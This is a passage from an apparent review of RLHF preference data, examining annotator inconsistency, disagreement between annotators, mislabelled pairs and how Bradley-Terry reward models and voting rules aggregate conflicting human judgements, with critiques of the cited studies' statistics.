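Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets with 100-point scores. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to language models and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

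These rates overstate how often people contradict themselves. PRISM participants scored replies, but the researchers searched for pairs with similar prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the person gave different scores to different texts, which can be reasonable. The overall PRISM rate also depends on which pairs the researchers include. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, which is close to the median annotator's rate but nearly three times the headline figure.

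PluriHarms measures annotators' consistency by comparing their scores on seven pairs of similar prompts, and nobody scored the same prompt twice. Four of the pairs differ in ways that ought to affect the score. For example, one prompt asks how a middle school records and shares grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. An annotator who scores the second prompt 20 points higher because of this difference still counts as inconsistent.

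The other three pairs are a better test because both prompts ask for essentially the same thing in different words. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of the 281 scored pairs, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

| Subject of both prompts | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
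|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

The last two rows have similar rates of large differences but need different remedies. Individual scores for the app moved in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so asking more people would give a stable average. For the reactor, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and asking more people would only measure that shift more precisely. It is debatable whether the shift is a mistake, because one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and "ignoring alarms", in the first wording, may reasonably sound more reckless than "maximize reactor power output", in the second.

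### Four explanations for a changed score

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four categories. A non-attitude, a term from survey research, is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. A constructed preference is an opinion someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change when something else does. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when someone misreads the reply or misunderstands the scale. The last category is a genuine preference, which may still be unsettled.

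They applied this scheme to 44 cases in which one PRISM participant had given different scores to exactly the same prompt and reply from the same model:

| Category | Example | One person's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question |
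| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63 and 85 | 1 | Keep |

Non-attitudes make up 57% of these 44 cases. The figure doesn't apply to human feedback in general, because the researchers selected only cases with scores at least 15 points apart. They also couldn't observe what participants were thinking, and classified cases largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such an exchange. A greeting almost automatically fails that test, and they classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. Few developers need a precise reward for a greeting. Someone who clicked carelessly might also have given the same scores.

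### What happens when inconsistent annotators are left out

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across a random set of prompts. They then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and checked whether most of them gave a score above 50.

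Their detailed results suggest that removing the less consistent half of annotators changes about 11% of verdicts, which is less than the published figure. Drawing only from the more consistent half, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, so the published figure probably combines them.

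Another problem is that the measure compares a person's scores for different prompts on one theme, not repeated scores for one prompt. Someone who gives 95 to everything about weapons counts as highly consistent, while someone who gives 10 to a question about medieval swords and 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions counts as inconsistent, even if they would repeat both scores exactly. This may also help explain why the "inconsistent" half gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, since people who judge case by case will find some prompts on an alarming theme harmless. The result is good evidence that verdicts from five people depend on which five are asked, but weaker evidence that unstable judgement is the reason.

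Ghafouri and colleagues consider several other explanations for their findings, including that annotators weren't paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and subject, and persist among people who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently. This makes it less likely that the inconsistencies come from a group of annotators who never pay attention, but careful people could still have brief lapses, which seem especially likely on greetings.

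Alternatively, a richer statistical model, such as a Bradley-Terry model with a separate reliability parameter for each annotator, might account for the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues object that the inconsistency leans towards permissive scores, which ordinary noise models handle badly, and that the four categories need different treatments. The first objection is not decisive, because a model could also estimate how lenient each person is. The second is stronger, because no noise model can distinguish a guess from a minority view if each person has judged each item only once.

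They also tested whether age, education, politics and other traits predicted a person's inconsistency. These explained almost none of it, so developers probably can't screen for it in advance. (Whether such traits predict what people prefer is a separate question.)

### How often people prefer opposite answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined disagreement between annotators. They used individual labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose labels had been public only in combined form. MultiPref has four annotators for each of 10,000 preference pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Preferences diverged for 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators on both sides had a strong preference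 in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was low in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, a measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. MultiPref's lower figure may reflect its task and prompts rather than less careful annotators. Its annotators compared responses directly, while HelpSteer2's scored each response separately, and MultiPref also has many prompts meant to elicit harmful answers.

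The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
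| Format | Numbered points or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Artistic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
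| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Whether to explain or to apologize when a question contains a prejudice | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Errors contributed to only a minority of disagreements, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that most come from individual preferences. Their classification is reasonably repeatable, as three of them labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset and reached a kappa of about 0.6. But they inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the annotators for their reasons. When one answer has 356 words and the other 53, length is an obvious possible cause of disagreement. Showing that this reflects taste would require evidence that the people who chose the short answer here also choose short answers elsewhere.

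A high rate of disagreement doesn't by itself show that people want different things, because people with the same tastes can also disagree this often if their choices waver. By the formula above, someone who repeats their choice 68% of the time picks their usual favourite 80% of the time. If four such people all leaned towards the same answer in each pair, they would be unanimous on only 41% of pairs ($0.8^4 + 0.2^4$) and would appear to disagree on the other 59%, compared with 39% in MultiPref. The two figures are not directly comparable, since MultiPref allows ties, excludes splits in which every preference was slight, and concerns other people's questions.

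### Several acceptable answers

Annotators may also disagree about which answer is better while agreeing that both are fine. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 Malaysian participants. They chose Malaysia because it has many ethnic, religious and regional groups, and they use its independence date as an example. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which added Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, dates from 1963. Both answers are defensible, but a forced choice would mark one as worse.

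The study used 107 prompts based on topics in Malaysian online discussions, each with three AI-written responses. Three participants judged every response "acceptable" or "not acceptable" and gave a short reason. They could accept all three responses or none. For 85 prompts (79.4%), a majority accepted at least two responses. Chua and colleagues take this as evidence of a consensus that is lost when a reward model is trained on a single winner.

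The 79% figure, however, is almost exactly what chance would produce. Participants marked 625 of 963 responses acceptable, or 64.9%. Suppose that every rating were an independent draw with that probability. A response would then win a majority of three raters with probability

$$0.649^3 + 3 \times 0.649^2 \times 0.351 = 0.717$$

and at least two of the three responses would do so for 80% of prompts. If the three raters instead always agreed with each other, the figure would be 72%. The statistic barely distinguishes complete agreement from none, and mostly reflects the fact that participants accepted about two thirds of what they read.

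Chance and tie-breaking can also explain a second result. When Chua and colleagues kept only the most accepted response to each prompt, the first of the three responses won 57 times, the second 36 times and the third 14 times, although the second had the most acceptances overall. Ties are common with three raters, and their definition doesn't say how to break them. If the ratings were independent and ties went to whichever response came first, the expected numbers of wins would be 58, 35 and 14. Chua and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that picking one winner exaggerates its lead.

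The participants' written reasons are better evidence than these counts, since many describe a coherent local or practical point of view. The study also shows that people often find more than one answer acceptable, which a forced choice can't record. But a person can accept two answers and still clearly prefer one, so the result doesn't show that a reward model should score them equally.

### Wrong labels

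Some labels seem to be mistakes. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels in Anthropic-HH, an early public preference dataset, against eight reward models that scored well on RewardBench. All eight models disagreed with the human label on 7.1% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed on another 18.7%. The researchers therefore call more than a quarter of the dataset unreliable.

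Disagreement with reward models doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the models also learned from preference data and may share the same biases. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people relabel 160 pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. The more reward models agreed with the original label, the more often the new annotators agreed with it too. The researchers then looked for reasons in three groups of pairs:

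| Reason | All eight models and most new annotators opposed the label | New annotators disagreed with each other | Most new annotators called both responses bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label was a mistake | 64% | 2% | 0% |
| Question is highly subjective | 6% | 28% | 0% |
| People used different criteria | 6% | 29% | 25% |
| People set different thresholds | 6% | 37% | 0% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 0% | 39% |
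| Both responses false or irrelevant | 9% | 4% | 36% |

In one clear mistake, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The original annotator chose a response that suggested board games again over one that proposed dancing, hiking and cooking. But all eight models contradict the label on only 7.1% of the pairs in the dataset. If 64% of those labels are mistakes, they make up less than 5% of all labels. The pairs on which the models were divided may contain other mistakes, but the study doesn't show that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

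When the new annotators disagreed with each other, the researchers almost never attributed this to a mistake in the original label. The annotators mostly differed over what counts, or how much of it is enough. This fits Zhang and colleagues' classification, although the groups are small here too.

Feedback from ordinary users has a different pattern of errors. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the training of a medical assistant at Alibaba. They judged 96% of "like" clicks in a random sample to be reasonable, but only 76% of "dislike" clicks. They don't give the sample size. If the figures are right, a dislike is six times as likely as a like to be a poor guide to the answer's quality, perhaps because people also click "dislike" when they are frustrated or don't like what they're told about their health. That makes clicks especially poor for identifying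 bad answers, which is what developers most need them for. Written complaints, like those of the engineers who used a coding agent, may be better, because people usually mention what went wrong.

Xu and colleagues report that even medical experts saw no clear difference in correctness between the two answers in up to half of all pairs. If half the pairs were ties and experts had to choose anyway, two experts who guessed on the ties and agreed on the rest would agree only 75% of the time. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time, and AI annotators did so about 64% of the time. It is hard to say whether 70% reflects poor judgement or difficult choices without knowing how many of those cases were close to ties.

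### Telling the causes apart

A developer can't identify the cause of a disagreement from one label per person, but a few extra questions narrow it down:

| What the developer does | Mistake | Unstable judgement | Different reading of the criterion | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the same person again later | Answer may change | Answer often changes | Answer stays | Answer stays |
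| Points out the relevant fact | Answer changes | Answer may change | Answer usually stays | Answer usually stays |
| Defines the criterion precisely | Little effect | Answer may become steadier | People mostly agree | People still disagree |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. This is cheap, adding $250 to a $5,000 project in their example. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to estimate consistency across a whole dataset but gives only a rough estimate for each annotator. With 20 repeats, someone who gives the same answer 70% of the time in the long run will usually score between 50% and 90%.

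Repeats are most useful when several people judge the same pair. Let $q$ be the probability that a particular person picks response A, and let it vary from person to person. If repeated judgements are independent, then

$$P(\text{same person agrees}) - P(\text{two people agree}) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where the variance is taken across people. Suppose annotators repeat their own choice 74% of the time. If two different annotators also agree 74% of the time, the variance is zero. Everyone leans the same way and wavers equally, and collecting more labels will reveal the shared preference. If two annotators agree only 55% of the time, the variance is 0.095, so typical individuals differ from the average probability by about 0.3. These are stable differences between people, and collecting more labels will not remove them.

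None of the studies above measured both how consistent annotators are with themselves and how often they agree with each other on the same pairs. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgements, but each judged only their own questions. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair once. Until a study has several people judge the same pairs more than once, it will remain unclear how much of the disagreement in preference data comes from lasting differences between people.

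Even a large variance doesn't show whether annotators have different values or read the instructions differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check. Narrower questions can expose these different readings. Xu and colleagues found that annotators tended to favour shorter answers when judging correctness and longer ones when judging completeness. So two people who disagree about which answer is "better" may agree about which is more correct and which is more complete, and differ only in which quality they had in mind. Interviews can also expose different readings, as can a standard method from educational testing, which compares people who answer alike on most items and looks for items that one group still answers differently.

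Disagreements that come from real differences in values should persist even if the annotators repeat the task a week later or the task is reasonably reworded. For example, two annotators may agree that an answer about disciplining a pet is accurate, clear and complete, but disagree about whether a chatbot should give it.

Clearer instructions are an imperfect test, however, because they can raise agreement without changing what annotators prefer. If new guidelines tell annotators to prefer brief answers, agreement will rise even if half of them would still rather read the long one. The developer could easily mistake this for consensus. One safeguard is to ask annotators separately which answer follows the guidelines better and which they would choose for themselves.

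## What does a single reward learn from conflicting judgements?

When annotators disagree, an ordinary reward model still gives each response one number. For two responses with plenty of labels, the gap between those numbers depends only on the share of labels favouring each response, so it doesn't show whether annotators were firm or wavering, or how much they cared.

### From shares of labels to a reward gap

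Suppose many people judge the same pair by a plain choice, and a share $p$ of their labels favours A. The average loss per label is then the soft-label loss for graded preferences, with $p$ in place of $z$, so training settles on the same reward gap:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 60% of labels favour A, the gap is 0.41. If 90% do, it is 2.20.

The gap is 0.41 whether 60 out of 100 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 waver but lean slightly towards A. If a policy then learns to give answer A, 40 people in the first group get an answer they firmly reject, while nobody in the second group minds much.

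Tuning can turn a modest gap into a lopsided policy. Under the objective with the drift penalty, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If the frozen copy gives both answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.41 makes the policy about 58 times as likely to give A as B, so a 60/40 split among people becomes a 98/2 split in the policy's answers. With $\beta = 1$, the policy would reproduce the 60/40 split.

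Developers often replace the labels on a pair with a majority vote before training, which discards even more. If all 100 people vote, A wins and the 40 votes for B leave no trace. The pair looks exactly like one on which everyone agreed, and the fitted gap has no upper limit. Real panels are much smaller, and a panel of three will sometimes have a majority for B. Over many similar pairs, some evidence of the split therefore survives, but the reward model learns an exaggerated version of it:

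| Population share for A | Gap from individual labels | Gap from majorities of three | Gap from majorities of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

These figures assume that the reward model treats the pairs as alike. In practice, most pairs have one or a few labels, so a model can estimate $p$ only by generalizing from other pairs with similar differences.

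### A slight majority against a strong minority

Now suppose that 51 people slightly prefer A and 49 strongly prefer B. Say that each of the 51 gains 1 point of welfare from getting A instead of B, and each of the 49 loses 5. If everyone chooses their favourite, the fitted gap is $\log(51/49) = 0.04$, so A gets the higher reward. The average change in welfare from choosing A is

$$0.51 \times 1 - 0.49 \times 5 = -1.94$$

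so B is much the better choice on average.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. If 80% of users are in this group, the answer with the grant information gets a reward 1.39 lower than the one without it. Including the information raises average welfare if each low-income student gains more than four times what each of the other users loses by reading it.

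Graded preferences can reverse the result. Take the 51/49 example again, with the conversions used earlier for "slightly better" and "much better":

| Treatment of preference strength | Fitted gap (positive favours A) |
|---|---|
| Ignored | +0.04 |
| Soft labels (0.75 and 1) | −0.48 |
| Margins (1 and 3) | −0.83 |
| Scaled loss (1 and 3) | −1.06 |

Discarding slight preferences, as Llama 3's developers did, would leave only labels for B. All of these methods now favour B, but they rely on everyone meaning the same thing by "much better". They also encourage exaggeration, since the 51 could win by claiming a strong preference.

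Inconsistent annotators can help here. Suppose each person chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the welfare difference as their personal reward gap. People with a difference of 1 then choose A only 73% of the time, while those with a difference of 5 choose B more than 99% of the time. A gets 38% of all labels, and ordinary training correctly favours B. Inconsistency that looks like noise in one person's labels can therefore carry information about how much people care, but only if people are less consistent when they care less. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that they are, but the samples are small.

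### When there are more than two responses

With three or more responses, a response's reward depends on how it does against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this for data with hidden context, which means anything that influences a label but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The annotator's identity is one example, and the criterion the annotator had in mind is another. They proved that the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule:

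$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of labels that rank $a$ above $b$. The Borda count is the average share of comparisons that a response wins. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score.

The reason is visible in the slope of the loss. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

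$$\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

(Both sums count a response as beating itself half the time.) The left side is the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five people and three colours, which works equally well with answers to a question. Three people prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, and the detailed one to a technical one. The other two put the detailed answer first, the technical one second and the brief one last. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to their choices gives:

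| Answer | Wins against brief | Wins against detailed | Wins against technical | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Detailed | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 0.31 |
| Technical | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | −1.24 |

Three of the five people rank the brief answer first, but the detailed answer gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer the detailed answer to the brief one, when only 40% do.

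Without the technical answer in the sample, the brief one would have won by 0.41. Everyone considers the technical answer worse than the detailed one, but including it changes which answer comes first. When developers sample the three kinds of answer at different rates, the comparisons count in proportion to those rates, and the detailed answer wins only if technical answers make up more than a fifth of the samples. Which model writes the responses can therefore affect the ranking even if the annotators and their opinions stay the same.

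Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, when people choose consistently, a response's Borda count is its average percentile across each person's ranking. A person's first choice therefore counts the same whether it saves them from disaster or is only slightly nicer than the alternatives. That hurts the low-income students in the grant example. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

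Borda ranking matches the average-utility ranking if the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Ordinary random noise often meets this condition. Disagreement over refusals or length probably doesn't, because it affects some responses much more than others. Outside such special cases, no algorithm can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

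How much average utility can a developer lose? *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper limit for people who waver in the Bradley-Terry way. With utilities between 0 and 1, the best response has at most

$$\left(\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}\right)^2$$

times the average utility of the Borda winner, where $k$ measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities. With $k = 1$, the limit is 1.17, so little can go wrong. With $k = 5$, it is 6.4, and for people who never waver there is no limit. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller.

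### Would another voting rule do better?

The brief answer in the example is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other answer in a majority vote. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF doesn't always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, always does. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, instead of fitting a score to each response.

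That isn't obviously an improvement, because choosing the brief answer gives two of the five people their least favourite, while nobody ranks the detailed answer last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that the Borda count favours this kind of consensus option and smooths over sharp disagreement. A developer who wants an assistant that few people find useless might reasonably prefer the Borda count.

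Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can match all three majorities. Each answer wins half its comparisons overall, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same reward and predicts a 50/50 split on each pair, where people split 67/33.

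Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counts give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with five people, the three who want the brief answer can get it by pretending to prefer the technical answer to the detailed one, which cuts the detailed answer's wins from seven to four. Paid annotators have little motive to do this, but organized users of a public feedback button might. *Random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences, removes the incentive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats it as a central example of a rule that people can't manipulate. Random dictatorship also gives every minority a share of the answers, even if almost everyone else finds that minority's preferred answer terrible.

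Economists have known since the 1950s that no rule avoids every such problem. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for turning any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can do all three of these things: respect every unanimous preference, rank two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid always following the same person. Borda fails the second condition, as the technical answer showed. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this theorem and one by Amartya Sen to RLHF. According to Sen's theorem, a rule that respects unanimous preferences can guarantee at most one person the final say over matters private to them. Using ratings instead of rankings avoids Arrow's theorem, but then the developer has to assume that one person's 4 means the same as another's.

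Given these theorems, breaking some voting axiom is not enough reason to object to RLHF. But some rules are still better than others, and a reward model can do worse than the Borda count. The Borda count is Pareto optimal, which means that if everyone prefers A to B, it ranks A higher. A reward model may not be, because it has to calculate rewards from features of the text and can't set each response's reward freely. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats written principles as the voters. It describes an earlier proof that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, one response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward.

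This can happen when two responses are almost identical. Ranking them wrongly barely raises the loss, so comparisons between very different responses determine the feature weights, and these weights may put the near-identical pair in the wrong order. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two, within certain limits on their parameters. For weighted sums, they restore Pareto optimality under idealized conditions, where comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in feature space and the differences are equally large. This suggests that choosing comparisons carefully could help. However, the failures come from specially constructed examples, and their frequency in large reward models is unknown.

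*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Xiao and colleagues defend RLHF on the grounds that it follows pairwise majorities and chooses Condorcet winners when only one person labels each comparison. But the "majority" on each pair is then a single person. If the labels form a consistent order, counting each answer's wins reproduces that order, whatever the rest of the population thinks. In the earlier example, a randomly chosen annotator would put the detailed answer above the brief one 40% of the time.

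Voting theory is also an imperfect guide because its results usually assume that everyone ranks all the options. In RLHF, each annotator compares only a few pairs of responses, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has judged. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) discusses how differences between voting and RLHF affect what the theorems imply.

### What trained reward models do with contested pairs

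In theory, a reward model trained on every individual label should give contested pairs smaller reward gaps than agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where they had already measured diverging preferences. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models either on majority labels or on each annotator's label separately, then evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset.

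On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average winning probability of 79%. Training on all labels lowered this to 67%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it lowered the average from 66% to 58%. But Zhang and colleagues found that, with either set of labels, the gaps between responses were similar on contested and agreed pairs.

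The regression models trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings show the pattern clearly:

| Annotators' judgements | Average reward gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 1.57 |
| Mostly tied | 0.86 |
| Diverged | 1.22 |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The gap on the most sharply contested pairs was 85% as large as on agreed pairs, and larger than on contested pairs in general. A plausible explanation is that the model detects a big difference between the responses, such as a refusal versus a full answer, but can't predict from the text that people will disagree about which is better.

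Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a small gap could serve as a warning that people would strongly disagree. They used a measure called AUROC, which is 1 if the warning perfectly separates contested pairs from the rest and 0.5 if it is no better than chance. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so a small gap was useless for this purpose. Some similarity between contested and agreed pairs is appropriate, since the definition of divergence includes three-to-one splits, for which the ideal Bradley-Terry gap is still 1.10. That doesn't explain why the gap was larger on pairs with strong preferences on both sides. (Models that output a spread of rewards aim to recover the missing information.)

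Larger models had similar trouble identifying ties. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a public reward model, gave the response it scored higher an average winning probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed which response was better, and 76% on ties.

Conflicting criteria can have the same effect as conflicting people. In Anthropic-HH, annotators judged about half of the pairs for helpfulness and the rest for harmlessness, but an ordinary reward model doesn't receive the criterion used for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one model on each half and a third on both, and tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

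| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Matched people's helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but gave the harmful response the higher score almost seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. An annotator who cared about harm and one who cared about helpfulness would both have had good reasons for their labels. The error comes from pooling the labels without recording whether each one is about helpfulness or harm.

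A related experiment on hate speech suggests that majority labels make models overconfident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) trained small language models to classify posts that three people had each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. With majority labels, accuracy was 80% on unanimous posts and 58% on posts where the labellers disagreed. When the model misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%. Soft labels lowered this to 65% but didn't significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy was measured against the majority label, which is unreliable on contested posts, so soft labels could hardly have raised it much. These models are classifiers, not reward models, but both learn from the same kind of simplified label.

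### Should developers keep the contested examples?

An early study of summarization suggests that developers may not want to train only on pairs where people agree, even if contested labels cause trouble. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons from a public OpenAI dataset: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced mix, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

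The mixed set gave the most accurate reward model on 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs, and the low-agreement set clearly gave the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
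| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Their explanation is that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so these pairs teach a model to spot obvious faults. Harder pairs teach it to judge subtler qualities, such as whether a summary selects the important points. At the other extreme, a pair that splits 22 annotators 11 to 11 gives almost no information about which summary is better. This explanation is plausible, but the random and mixed sets had nearly the same spread of agreement, and their correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35 respectively. Such a large difference between similar sets suggests that the choice of pairs matters a lot, and that the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The most reliable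 finding is that low-agreement pairs gave poor results.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected new human ratings to test several ways of handling disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five AI responses to prompts about gender, many of them hostile, on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 5,475 ratings of each quality across 1,761 responses. The ratings of a response differed in 85% of cases, counting even a 4 and a 5 as different.

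Some of the variation was related to raters' demographics. The published percentages compare the odds of giving a higher rating, so they overstate the differences in how people scored. For example, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating. If a woman has a 50% chance of giving at least a certain rating, a comparable man has a 45% chance.

| Group | Compared with | Quality | Change in odds of a higher rating |
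|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −21% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +28% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | +58% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% |
| People aged 51 to 60 | People aged 18 to 30 | Helpfulness | −41% |

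Ali and colleagues tested 70 such differences, so three or four would look significant by chance. The two for conservatives are the weakest of the seven. Most disagreement also occurred within groups. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning, so an annotator's group is a weak predictor of how that person will rate a particular response.

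The team then tuned seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters using direct preference optimization (DPO). The results are relevant to reward models because DPO fits its implied reward with the same Bradley-Terry loss. An AI judge scored the tuned models' toxicity from 0 to 1 and agreed with human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses.

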